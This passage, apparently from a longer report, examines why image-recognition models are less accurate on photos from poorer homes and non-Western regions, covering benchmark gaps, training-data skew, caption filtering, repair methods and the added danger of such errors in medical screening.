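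On GeoDE, CLIP named 85.8% of objects correctly in Europe and 78.7% in Africa. A model trained on ImageNet pictures was much less accurate, at 69.9% and 62.7%, but the gap between the two regions was almost the same. Regional gaps were larger for some objects. CLIP recognised 88% of European fences but 60% of African ones, and 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia.

With 40 objects and six regions, some differences like these will appear by chance. To check this, Ramaswamy and colleagues randomly assigned the pictures to six made-up regions 500 times and recorded how much accuracy varied between them. For 31 of the 40 objects, at least one real region fell outside the range that covered 95% of the random results. When the range was widened to account for testing 40 objects, 21 still did, which is more than chance can plausibly explain.

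Newer models have nearly solved GeoDE but not Dollar Street. The largest model that Wang and colleagues trained got 4.8% of GeoDE wrong and 47.4% of Dollar Street. Their measure of disparity was 2.7 between regions on GeoDE and 32.1 between income levels on Dollar Street. A developer who reported only the GeoDE result could fairly say that the model works about equally well around the world, but would leave out the homes where it fails. Dollar Street's awkward labels may cause some of the errors, but they alone could explain why errors are so much more common in poor homes only if the labels are also worse there.

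*DINOv3* (2025) describes an image encoder that scored 69.6% on images from low-income homes and 90.9% on images from high-income ones. In *STAMP* (September 2026), Mahbub and Biswas published results for 27 ImageNet classifiers on 1,600 Dollar Street images. The best-ranked models scored higher across all homes but gained more points in the richer ones. The sample included only homes with incomes of $210 to $1,841 a month, so it left out the poorest. None of these results covers a current chat model, so anyone who wants to use one on these populations would have to test it.

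### What the errors have in common

A gap doesn't explain itself. In the published version of their study, *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson and colleagues tried to find out what the misread pictures share. CLIP's five best guesses included the right name for 93% of pictures from high-income homes, 83% from middle-income homes and 62% from low-income homes. The annotators who had compared the photographs with typical ones chose from 16 factors, such as pose, colour or texture, and the researchers calculated an error ratio for each factor:

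error ratio = (P(factor ∣ error) − P(factor)) / P(factor)

A ratio of zero means the factor is as common among the model's mistakes as among all pictures, and a ratio of 1 means it is twice as common. Texture had the highest ratio for CLIP, at 0.88, followed by objects that were partly hidden or looked too small. Texture also differed most with income. Annotators ticked it for 10.2% of pictures from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes. Image resolution, an obvious possible cause, had almost no correlation with accuracy.

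These are only associations. An unusual texture might cause the mistakes, or it might just be common in homes whose pictures are hard to classify for other reasons. Gustafson and colleagues therefore compared an ordinary network with one that other researchers had trained to rely less on texture. On low-income pictures marked for texture, accuracy rose from 25.2% to 29.3%, while overall accuracy rose by only 0.8 points. So texture does seem to be a cause, but a small one. If a tenth of low-income pictures have unusual textures, a four-point gain on those would raise accuracy across all low-income pictures by about 0.4 points, a small part of the 31-point gap.

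### Crossing two attributes

The comparisons so far have used one attribute at a time, which can hide the group a model serves worst. Suppose a model's error rate is 1% for lighter-skinned men, 5% for lighter-skinned women, 5% for darker-skinned men and 33% for darker-skinned women, with equal numbers in each group. The error rate is then 3% for men and 19% for women. It is also 3% for lighter-skinned people and 19% for darker-skinned people, so neither comparison reveals the 33% error rate for darker-skinned women.

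*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made this kind of comparison well known. It audited commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph of the face. The systems had substantially higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later studied the audit's effect on commercial products and, according to Goyal and colleagues, concluded that audits with the right measures could reduce errors for groups such as darker-skinned women. That is a good argument for publishing results for combinations of traits, such as skin tone and gender, though it doesn't show that a company's other products have improved.

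Crossing attributes also helps to separate the effects of those that go together. In Dollar Street, region and income are correlated. Goyal and colleagues used 289 of its homes. Of the 63 in Africa, 37 had low incomes and only three had high ones. None of the 34 in Europe had low incomes, so you can't use this set to compare poor Europeans with poor Africans.

*DINOv3* follows the same procedure as Goyal and colleagues, and reports 69.6% accuracy for low-income homes, 85.7% for middle-income and 90.9% for high-income. If only income mattered, Africa's mix of homes would give it an accuracy of (37 × 69.6 + 23 × 85.7 + 3 × 90.9) / 63 = 76.5%, and the actual figure was 76.7%. Europe's mix would give 88.3%, and the actual figure was 90.7%. Differences in income therefore predict about 12 of the 14 points between the two continents. By the same method, differences in region predict only about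 7 of the 21 points between high-income and low-income homes.

This suggests that the gap between Africa and Europe on Dollar Street is largely a gap between poor and rich homes. The calculation can't prove this, because most of the low-income homes are in Africa, so anything peculiar to African homes also affects the low-income score. Separating the two effects would require photographs of more rich homes in Africa and some poor homes in Europe.

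### How many pictures are enough

Suppose a model gets 85% of 200 pictures right in one region and 75% of 200 in another. The usual 95% interval for the gap is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of pictures. The square root comes to about 0.04, so the interval runs from about 2 to 18 points. The model probably is worse in the second region, but the difference could be too small to matter or nearly twice as large as it looks.

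A test of a medical model can be less informative than its size suggests, because only ill patients count towards sensitivity. Suppose two groups have 50 ill patients each, and the model flags 90% of them in one group and 80% in the other. The gap is again 10 points, but the interval now runs from about −4 to 24. The model might be slightly better for the second group, or it might miss far more of its ill patients, and the test is too small to show which. A paper that reported "no significant difference" would be correct, but many readers would take it to mean that the model is fair.

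A test needs about 200 ill patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. If one person in a hundred is ill, researchers would have to examine about 20,000 people per group, unless they recruit extra patients already known to be ill.

The formula also assumes that the pictures are independent, but pictures from the same home share a camera, a photographer and lighting. Dollar Street has about 53 different images per home. The standard correction divides the number of pictures by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pictures per home and ρ is the correlation between the model's successes on two pictures from the same home. If the 200 pictures from each region came from 20 homes, with 10 per home and a ρ of 0.2, they would be equivalent to 200 / 2.8, or about 71, independent pictures. The interval would widen to between −3 and 23 points, which includes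 zero, so the difference between regions would no longer be clear.

Goyal and colleagues calculate accuracy for each home first and then average the homes in a group, so that a home with many pictures doesn't dominate. They compare regions rather than countries because most countries have too few homes for a useful confidence interval. A test set is much more informative with ten pictures from each of 100 homes than with 100 pictures from each of ten.

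### Which gap to report

Even with plenty of data, people can disagree about whether a model has become fairer, because there are several ways to measure a gap. The absolute gap is the difference between the two groups' accuracies. The ratio of error rates divides the worse group's error rate by the better group's. Worst-group accuracy uses only the worse group's accuracy. The table shows all three measures for three image encoders, using the Dollar Street scores in *DINOv3*. SEERv2 is the oldest encoder. Accuracy is lowest for the low-income group among the three income groups, so the low-income column also gives worst-group accuracy.

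| Encoder | Low-income accuracy | High-income accuracy | Absolute gap | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 86.6% | 26.9 points | 3.0 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 90.5% | 23.1 points | 3.4 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 90.9% | 21.3 points | 3.3 |

From SEERv2 to DINOv3, the absolute gap in accuracy shrank by more than five points, and accuracy for the worst group rose by almost ten. But the newer model is less equal by another measure, the ratio of the error rate in poor homes to that in rich ones. The ratio rose from 3.0 to 3.3 because errors fell by about a third in rich homes and by only a quarter in poor ones. Most people in the poorer homes would presumably still prefer DINOv3, which is a reason not to judge a model by the ratio alone.

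The absolute gap can mislead too. If an update takes a model from 90% and 70% accuracy in two groups to 80% and 68%, the gap falls from 20 points to 12, and the ratio of error rates falls from 3 to 1.6. The model looks fairer by both measures even though it makes more mistakes in both groups. Of the three measures, only worst-group accuracy gets worse, falling from 70% to 68%.

Worst-group accuracy gets noisier as the number of groups grows. If a model were exactly 80% accurate on each of 20 groups, and a test had 50 independent pictures per group, the worst group would typically score about 70% by chance. Crossing attributes makes this worse because each new attribute multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer pictures in each. One remedy is to choose the groups before the test and check any alarming result on new pictures.

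Percentage drops are also confusing when reported alone, because the reader can't tell how they were calculated. *DINOv3* reports a 23% drop for low-income homes, which is a relative figure calculated by dividing the gap of 21.3 points by 90.9. For the older DINOv2, the gap between Europe and Africa is 15.7 points, or just over 17% in relative terms, but *DINOv2* (2023) gives it as 25.7%, which matches neither figure. Gustafson and colleagues happen to report the same 25.7% drop for CLIP, though the accuracies in their chart give a gap of 31 points, or a relative drop of 33%.

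It is therefore best to publish the accuracy for every group, with the number of pictures and homes it is based on, so that others can calculate whichever gap they need. For deciding whether to launch, worst-group accuracy is usually the most useful figure, because the people in that group need to know how well the model works for them and gain nothing if it gets worse for others. The ratio of error rates is more useful for asking who bears the mistakes of a system already in use. Whoever runs the test should choose the main measure beforehand, because a developer who chooses afterwards can pick the one that improved.

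## Whose images models learn from, and whether more data closes the gap

A model that names objects less accurately in poor homes may have seen too few pictures of such homes during training. If so, collecting more of them could help. But this explanation is hard to check, because most pictures on the web have no record of where they were taken.

### Tracing pictures to countries

Shankar and colleagues, who tested classifiers on pictures of grooms from Hyderabad, also made an early count of where training pictures came from. They inferred each picture's country from clues such as the surrounding text and data attached to its web address. Of the ImageNet pictures they could place, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, though China and India together had more than a third of the world's people at the time. In Open Images, 32% came from the United States,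 and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%.

Only about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images could be matched to a country, and the rest may have a different mix. But for China's share of the pictures to match its share of the world's population, almost a quarter of the unmatched ones would have to be Chinese, which is hard to believe.

Models now learn from billions of captioned web pictures, and the captions give another clue to where the pictures come from. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) analysed English captions from Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions, three public collections that developers use for training. It sampled up to a million captions mentioning each of 20 common things, such as houses, kitchens, cars and wedding dresses. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google chat model, picked out any place names, and a program looked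 these up in GeoNames, a database of places. Gemini used the closest matches and the rest of the caption to choose a country, because "Buffalo" can be a city or an animal and there is a Cambridge in both Britain and the United States. A separate classifier then removed pictures that didn't show the thing mentioned, such as a portrait of the people who live in a house.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that the method could assign to a country. African countries, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, accounted for 3.8%, and South American countries for 1.8%. Twelve of the top 15 countries were the same in all three collections, so a developer can't avoid the skew by switching between them.

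A country's share of the captions had a correlation of 0.82 with its gross domestic product (GDP). The size of an economy seems to matter more than how rich its people are, though Basu and colleagues conclude that wealthier countries appear more often. In Re-LAION, they found a correlation of 0.84 with total GDP and only 0.22 with GDP per person. The United States has the highest GDP and the most pictures, and may account for much of the correlation by itself.

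Each region's share also depends on the language of the captions. South America's share rose to 26.4% among Spanish captions from Re-LAION, and Japan ranked first among Japanese captions. So some of the missing pictures are already on the web, but training only on English captions leaves them out.

### How far to trust the count

Misread place names can't explain Africa's small share. On 5,000 captions the researchers labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the method identified were correct, and it found 93% of those it should have. It did about as well on sentences about ten low-GDP countries, including Botswana, Yemen and Tajikistan.

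Captions that don't indicate a place are a bigger problem, and they made up between 55% and 58% of each English collection. In Re-LAION the figure was 17% for hotels but 83% for kitchens, so the count is least informative about the insides of homes, where the tests in the previous section found the largest gaps. The captions that do name a place may also be unusual. A visitor is more likely than a Moroccan to write "a kitchen in Morocco", and if many captions come from visitors, models are trained on even fewer images of ordinary Moroccan kitchens than the count implies.

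Some evidence supports this worry. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) looked through a test collection of 100 pictures from each of 36 language regions and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of the pictures from non-Western countries.

A large number of pictures doesn't guarantee variety either. Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different pictures a collection contains:

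Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λs are the eigenvalues of an N × N table of the similarity between every pair of pictures, divided by N. The score ranges from 1, when all N pictures are identical, to N, when they are all completely different. In Re-LAION, the rank correlation between a country's number of pictures and their variety was only moderate, at 0.54. Norway had more pictures than Mexico but less variety, because so many of its pictures showed mountains, views and bridges.

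### When the developer discloses nothing

Most people who choose a model can't do any of this because they never see its training data. The public collections are a rough guide, since other developers also gather pictures from the web, but outsiders can't tell how closely a private collection resembles them.

Pouget and colleagues offer an indirect test, which works if the user can get the model's image features. Take a few photographs from each of several countries, compute their features, and fit a simple linear classifier that guesses the country. The best weights have an exact solution:

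W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Each row of X holds the features of one photograph, the matching row of Y marks its country, and λ is a constant that keeps the weights small. The classifier works only if the features already separate the countries, and a model trained on pictures of a few places is unlikely to learn such features. With 25 GeoDE photographs per country, the classifier identified the correct country 23.2% of the time using features from a model trained on English captions, and 36.5% of the time using features from one trained on captions from the whole world.

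The score means little unless the user also runs the same photographs through an open model with known training data and compares the results. A low score is a warning, but a high one shows only that the model can tell Ghana from Norway, not that it can name a Ghanaian stove.

Chat models usually return only text, so this test can't be run on them. A buyer can still ask the developer what share of the captions were in languages other than English, and whether another model filtered them. If the developer won't answer, the buyer can only test the model on pictures from the target population.

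### Do better models have wider gaps?

Better models might do well on everyone's pictures even if their training data are skewed. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing each of 98 models' accuracy on ImageNet with its accuracy on Dollar Street and GeoDE. The models ranged from small older networks to versions of CLIP trained on 2 billion captioned pictures.

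For each extra point on ImageNet, the models gained about 1.4 points on other standard tests, such as recognising sketches, but only about half a point on Dollar Street. Dollar Street accuracy also rose almost twice as fast on European pictures as on African ones, so the gap between the two continents more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest. On GeoDE, a model's ImageNet score was not significantly related to its gap. The paper's abstract reports the tripling but leaves out this limitation.

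One objection to measuring the gap in percentage points is that a model that gets everything wrong has no gap, so any useful model will look less fair than a useless one. For example, a weak model might name 10% of European objects and 5% of African ones, while a strong model names 40% and 24%. The gap more than triples, from 5 points to 16, but the odds of a right answer are 2.1 times as high for Europe as for Africa with both models, so by that measure the disparity is the same. These gains of 30 points in Europe and 19 in Africa are fairly close to the pattern that Richards and colleagues found.

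So the tripling is weak evidence that progress makes models less fair. Comparing only reasonably good models avoids most of the difficulty, and the change among them is much smaller. On Dollar Street, the ResNets, a family of older networks, had an average gap of 14.5 points, and the best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0 points.

Even that comparison is shaky, because the researchers scored the two kinds of model differently. CLIP chose among Dollar Street's own labels, while the ResNets chose among ImageNet's categories, where the right answer was "tile roof" for "roof" and "manufactured home" for "home". A ResNet that labelled a thatched roof as anything other than "tile roof" was therefore marked wrong. Most of the 98 models had also learned from the same ImageNet pictures, so the study mainly compares network designs. When Richards and colleagues compared models by the size of their training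 data, the results were too uncertain to show a clear trend.

Better models did not close the gap between rich and poor homes. A later family of image encoders, which led to DINOv3, reduced it somewhat but still left it at more than 20 points.

### A hundred times more data

Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much better test of data size. They trained models on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion captioned pictures from the web. Every model saw 100 billion examples, so those trained on the smallest collection saw each picture a hundred times, and those trained on the largest saw each one once. Models of the same size therefore used the same amount of computing, and any difference between them should come from the variety of the data. The table shows results for the largest of the three model sizes.

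| Measure | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error naming ImageNet objects | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Error naming Dollar Street objects | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Error naming GeoDE objects | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Error guessing where Dollar Street pictures come from | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Dollar Street gap between income groups | 32.2 points | 33.0 points | 32.1 points |
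| GeoDE gap between regions | 3.6 points | 3.0 points | 2.7 points |

The abstract reports that the last tenfold increase in data brought little improvement on Western-centred tests and more substantial gains on "tasks of cultural diversity". This is true of guessing where a picture comes from, for which the error fell by 5.4 points. But naming the objects in Dollar Street improved by only 1.2 points, not much more than the 0.7 on ImageNet. The medium-sized model got slightly worse at naming them, and the average gain across the three model sizes was about 0.2 points.

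Wang and colleagues also conclude that more data reduces the disparity between groups. On Dollar Street, the gap between the richest and poorest homes narrowed noticeably only for the smallest model, from 32.5 points to 29.0. It widened slightly for the medium model. With 100 times as much data, the largest model gained 1.8 points in the poorest homes, reaching 34.1%, and 1.6 points in the richest, reaching 66.1%.

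The gap on GeoDE does narrow, but this result needs to be interpreted as carefully as the wider gap in the study of 98 models. The largest model's error rate on African pictures was 1.75 times its rate on European ones with 1 billion training examples, and 1.71 times with 100 billion. Error rates fell by about the same proportion everywhere, so the absolute difference between them also shrank. More data therefore made the model more accurate on African pictures, but it still made more errors on them than on European ones.

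This is perhaps unsurprising, because the two smaller collections were random samples of the largest one. If African pictures made up 4% of the smallest, they made up about 4% of the largest. A model trained on the largest collection gets a greater variety of African kitchens, but those pictures have no more weight in the average error that training reduces.

Could longer training finish the job? Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's error as training went on:

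error = αx^(−c) + ε

Here x is the amount of training, α and c describe how fast the error falls, and ε is the error that would remain after endless training. For naming Dollar Street objects, the largest model's ε was about 44% with each of the three collections. For guessing locations, ε fell from 61.0% to 56.4% to 52.5% as the collection grew. Part of that 44% comes from Dollar Street's awkward labels, and no model could remove that part. Still, the curves give no reason to expect that another hundredfold increase in collection size would help much with household objects.

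Changing the mix of the data did more for neglected languages. Seven languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, together made up 0.8% of the collection. The researchers raised each of them to 1%, and the model became much better at matching pictures to captions in those languages and slightly worse in the others. They note that this agrees with Meta CLIP 2, a 2025 recipe for training on captions from around the world.

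### What filters throw away

Many captions in raw web data are file names, advertisements or nonsense, so most developers filter the data before training. They usually have an existing model such as CLIP score how well each caption fits its picture, and keep the highest-scoring pairs. A filter model trained mostly on English can't process Turkish, so it gives a good Turkish caption a low score, and developers discard the picture along with the caption.

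In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) measured what filtering removed from 128 million image-caption pairs. English captions made up about a third of the raw collection but most of what the filter ranked highest. The pictures lost included some of the *kiji*, Japan's national bird, and the *yalı*, a Turkish waterside house. Filtering also reduced the variety of ordinary objects, since stoves in pictures with non-English captions looked different from those in pictures with English ones.

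To undo this, the researchers translated every caption into English and ran the filter again. Translated captions now made up most of the top-ranked pairs, and about a third of the selected pictures were new. They then trained a small CLIP model from scratch on each version of the data.

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | GeoDE accuracy, worst region |
|---|---|---|
| English captions only, filtered | 28.3% | 66.6% |
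| All captions, filtered as they were | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| The same pictures with translated captions | 30.4% | 66.8% |
| All captions, translated and then filtered | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Second and fourth rows combined | 33.6% | 72.5% |

In the third row, translating the captions without choosing new pictures made the model worse, probably because machine translation garbles the fragments that people write under pictures. The gain in the fourth row must therefore come mostly from pictures that had been rejected by a filter that favoured English captions.

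In a comparison that kept the top 30% of image-caption pairs each time, translating captions into English before filtering raised GeoDE accuracy by 4.2 points on average and by 5.5 points in Africa. Europe had the second-largest gain, so the gap between Africa and Europe can't have narrowed much. African languages made up only a small part of the added data, and many of the new captions came from European languages other than English.

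Pouget and colleagues trained their models on a far larger scale, with 10 billion examples each. Their English-only model tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as the Milad Tower in Tehran for Toronto's CN Tower. A model trained on pictures from everywhere, with the captions translated, was more accurate than the English-only model by 5.6 points on landmarks, 1.4 on Dollar Street and 1.0 on GeoDE. The accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes fell from 32.5 points to 27.4, a larger drop than Wang and colleagues got from a hundred times more data. But accuracy on Dollar Street fell for pictures from North America and Europe.

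Training on worldwide data improved Nguyen's models on ImageNet but lowered the scores of Pouget's by 2.1 points. This is probably because Nguyen's smaller collection had few good English image-text pairs, so translated pairs replaced poor material, while in Pouget's larger collection they replaced English pairs that were just as useful for ImageNet, which is full of American pictures.

This drop in ImageNet accuracy explains why English-only training has lasted, since developers advertise ImageNet scores. Pouget and colleagues found two ways to reduce the drop. Training on worldwide data for the first five sixths of the time and on English data for the rest brought ImageNet accuracy back to 70.3%, level with the English-only model, but kept only about two of the 5.6 points gained on landmarks. Mixing worldwide and English data equally throughout lost 0.7 points on ImageNet and kept 4.5 on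 landmarks. The second method seems better for anyone with users outside the West, but it requires training a new model from scratch.

Filtering can help or harm, depending on the filter. Wang and colleagues compared training on 5 billion unfiltered English image-text pairs with training on 5 billion that had passed a CLIP filter. After the longest training, the filter had raised the error on Dollar Street objects from 49.4% to 51.4%, with a rise of 3.4 points in the richest homes and 0.8 in the poorest. A second filter, trained on multilingual data, lowered the Dollar Street error to 47.1%, but it made the model worse on GeoDE and much worse at guessing locations. Developers should therefore check what a filter removes and measure its effect on each group.

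### Cheap repairs for everyday images

Few users can retrain a model on billions of pictures, but some can adjust one they already have. General-purpose methods for making models more robust do little to narrow the regional gap. Richards and colleagues tried five of them on the same ResNet, and only AugMix, which trains on distorted and blended copies of each picture, narrowed the gap on both collections, by less than a point on Dollar Street. A network trained to rely less on texture had a slightly wider gap there, although Gustafson and colleagues had found that a similar network helped with unusual textures in poor homes.

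Retraining only the last layer worked much better. This method leaves a picture's features, f(x), unchanged and adjusts only W and b in the final scores, s = W·f(x) + b, using pictures from populations underrepresented in the original data. Richards and colleagues retrained an ImageNet model this way with five passes through part of Dollar Street. On the rest of Dollar Street, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the regional gap fell from 17.1 points to 5.5.

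Most of that jump probably has little to do with geography. Before retraining, the model had to guess among ImageNet's categories. Retraining taught it how Dollar Street uses its labels, including that a ceiling counts as a "tile roof". GeoDE is a fairer test because none of its pictures were used in the retraining. On the object types that the two collections share, accuracy on GeoDE rose from 65.4% to 77.0%, and the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6. Learning which labels to expect may still have helped, but a gain on pictures by other photographers suggests that the method does more than memorise one collection. A repeat of the experiment would need to keep all the pictures from one home in either the training set or the test set, because dividing them between the two would inflate the results.

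The method can succeed only if the features already distinguish the objects. If the network turns a clay stove and a flowerpot into nearly the same numbers, no choice of W will separate them. Very large collections may still help here, because richer features, such as those that let Wang's models predict locations, could make such objects easier to separate with a retrained last layer. None of these studies tested retraining the last layer of a model trained on a very large collection.

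A user with no pictures from the target population can change the captions that CLIP compares with a picture. *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues, 2024) tested several such changes. The simplest was to name the country, as in "a photo of a stove in Burundi". With one version of CLIP, this raised accuracy on Dollar Street by up to 5.4 points in Africa and 2.6 in Asia.

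They also asked GPT-3, an older language model, what each object looks like in each country. Each answer became a separate caption. An object's score was the picture's average similarity to all of that object's captions, so a roof didn't have to match every description of roofs in its country.

Their third method trains the caption itself. It replaces the words "a photo of a" with four vectors that training can adjust, a technique called soft prompting. If the only training pictures come from Europe, the vectors drift towards European versions of each object. Buettner and colleagues therefore added a penalty:

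loss = classification error + λ × (1 − average cosine similarity between learned and reference captions)

The reference captions are averages of the country descriptions for the places where the model will be used, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Trained on European pictures alone, this version beat other prompting methods by up to 2.8 points in Africa, 1.2 in Asia and 1.6 in the Americas. When trained on 16 European pictures of each object, it did better than a model trained on 12 pictures of each from the target regions.

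These are useful gains for almost no money, but the country is only a rough guide to what a home contains. The Dollar Street scores for DINOv3 suggested that much of the gap between Africa and Europe reflects the difference between poor and rich homes. A caption that describes a typical stove in Burundi as a village stove could make the model less accurate on photos of a modern flat in the capital. The method also depends on what a language model has learned about each country, so someone who knows the place should read the descriptions first.

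### Where the next dollar should go

More web data helps with things that appear online, but rarely. Landmarks are the best example. The largest model's error on them fell by more than nine points between 1 billion and 100 billion pictures, with most of the drop coming from the first tenfold increase. Household objects in poor homes are different, because families with little money and no smartphone put few pictures of their stoves online, and such pictures make up the same small proportion of a larger sample from the same web.

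A team concerned with a particular population would do better to spend the money on photographs from that population. At GeoDE's price of 87 cents a picture, 10,000 new ones would cost about $8,700, enough for 100 pictures of each of 100 kinds of object. The team could then retrain a model's last layer and set aside the pictures from some homes for testing. Those homes should include the poorest, because training on a hundred times more web data raised the largest model's score on them by less than two points.

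## Why an error that is tolerable elsewhere is dangerous in a clinic

If a photo app labels a groom's wedding clothes as chain mail, he is annoyed and deletes the label. But if a medical model makes the same kind of mistake and clears a chest X-ray that shows an early tumour, the patient goes home reassured, and by the time symptoms appear the tumour may be too advanced to cure.

### A wedding photo and a tumour

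A missed tumour can kill if no one catches the error in time, and it is harder to catch than a wrong label on a wedding photo. A groom whose clothes are mislabelled sees the mistake at once because he knows what he was wearing. The patient can't read an X-ray, and a doctor who can may not look closely at one the model has cleared. A false alarm leads to another test, which usually exposes the mistake, but a missed tumour doesn't prompt one.

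The groom can also correct his label ten years later without being harmed by the delay, but a patient whose disease is missed for a year cannot make up the lost treatment. False alarms can also do permanent harm if they lead to unnecessary surgery.

It can take years to find out that a model has missed a disease. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used laboratory results or three years of follow-up to establish which women in its mammogram study had cancer. By that standard, a hospital that installs a screening model today won't have a full count of the cancers the model missed until the end of 2029.

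One model can repeat the same mistake in many hospitals. An incompetent doctor might harm dozens of patients, but an AI's mistakes could affect hundreds of thousands, according to *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025). Hospitals feel obliged to buy the best system, so many may buy the same one. Few will pay to connect a second system to their records as a check.

Philosophers disagree about how bad it is to use one algorithm everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that it makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere. They do think that a variety of algorithms gives society more information, provided the single algorithm is no better than the alternatives. In medicine, the single algorithm may well be better, and a developer who finds a fault in it can fix that fault in every hospital at once.

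Buying different models may not protect patients much, because the models may miss the same people. If two models each miss 20% of ill people, both will miss the same 4% if their errors are independent, but the same 20% if their errors coincide. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared two older skin-cancer models on 656 images. On the darkest skin, both models failed on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than independent errors would predict, while on the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often than predicted. Two dermatologists' errors overlapped even more overall, so a second human opinion is also less independent than it seems, but their overlap was not significantly greater on dark skin than on light skin.

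Some everyday errors share these dangerous features. A blind person who asks a phone what is on the shelf can't see that it has mistaken soap for cheese, and a misread medicine label could be as harmful as a wrong diagnosis. A team that builds an app for blind users should therefore test it more like a medical device than a photo album. A social network's filter can remove pictures of a community's traditional dress millions of times before anyone notices the pattern, or leave up pictures that it should remove. Demeaning labels are easy to see and delete, but only after someone has been insulted.

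### The same test in two populations

A screening test's alarms can become much less reliable when it is moved to a population where the disease is rarer, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose both are 90% and a clinic tests 10,000 people. If 10% of them are ill, the test flags 900 of the 1,000 ill people and 900 of the 9,000 healthy ones, so half its alarms are right. If 1% are ill, it flags 90 of the 100 ill people and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are right.

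This percentage is the positive predictive value (PPV). With prevalence p, it is

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Now suppose the test's sensitivity also falls to 75% for one group. The table gives the results for 10,000 people from that group.

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Ill people flagged | Ill people missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
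| 10% | 90% | 900 | 100 | 900 | 50% |
| 10% | 75% | 750 | 250 | 900 | 45% |
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 75% | 75 | 25 | 990 | 7.0% |

The test misses two and a half times as many patients at either prevalence, which means 150 more people at 10% and 15 more at 1%. At 1%, a clinic would have trouble noticing the increase. It would see 1,065 positive results instead of 1,080, and the share that were correct would fall by just over one percentage point. Its negative results would still be right 99.7% of the time, because nearly everyone is healthy. Finding the 15 additional missed patients would require examining people the test had cleared.

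Counting errors isn't enough to choose between tests, because a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. The expected cost for N people is

cost = N × [p × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm]

Suppose a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed case as 50. The 50 is invented, and in practice doctors and patients would have to agree on a figure. At 1% prevalence, the drop in sensitivity raises the number of missed cases from 10 to 25, while false alarms stay at 990. Total harm therefore rises from 10 × 50 + 990 = 1,490 to 25 × 50 + 990 = 2,240.

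The clinic could lower the decision threshold for this group. Suppose this brings sensitivity back to 90% but cuts specificity to 80%, and that missing an ill person is 50 times as bad as raising a false alarm. At 10% prevalence, as there might be in a specialist hospital, the change finds 150 more ill people and adds 900 false alarms, or six for each extra patient found, so it is worthwhile. At 1% prevalence, as there might be in a village screening programme, it finds 15 more ill people and adds 990 false alarms, or 66 for each extra patient, so it isn't worthwhile.

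People are poor at accounting for how common a condition is when they interpret a test, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) tested how this combines with an AI with class imbalance, meaning uneven numbers of examples of each condition. In its made-up medical scenarios, the imbalance made people worse at judging when to rely on the AI. Together, the imbalance and base-rate neglect increasingly swayed people's decisions, even before they saw the AI's advice.

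### Why a doctor in the loop is only a partial safeguard

Hospitals usually have a doctor make the final decision. This works well if the doctor catches the model's mistakes, but people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they would have done better alone. Researchers call this automation bias.

Taib and colleagues tested ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided and the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with the AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

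Some of this drop may have occurred because the readers had become less willing to recall women by the second session. That would also explain why their specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the AI on 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly flagged. Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers also had little experience with such tools, and they might learn to be more wary when the AI flags nothing.

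If the figures hold elsewhere, they matter greatly for a group on which the model does badly. Of the 25 ill people the model missed in the example above, readers who caught 71% would leave about 7 undiagnosed, and readers who caught 39% would leave about 15.

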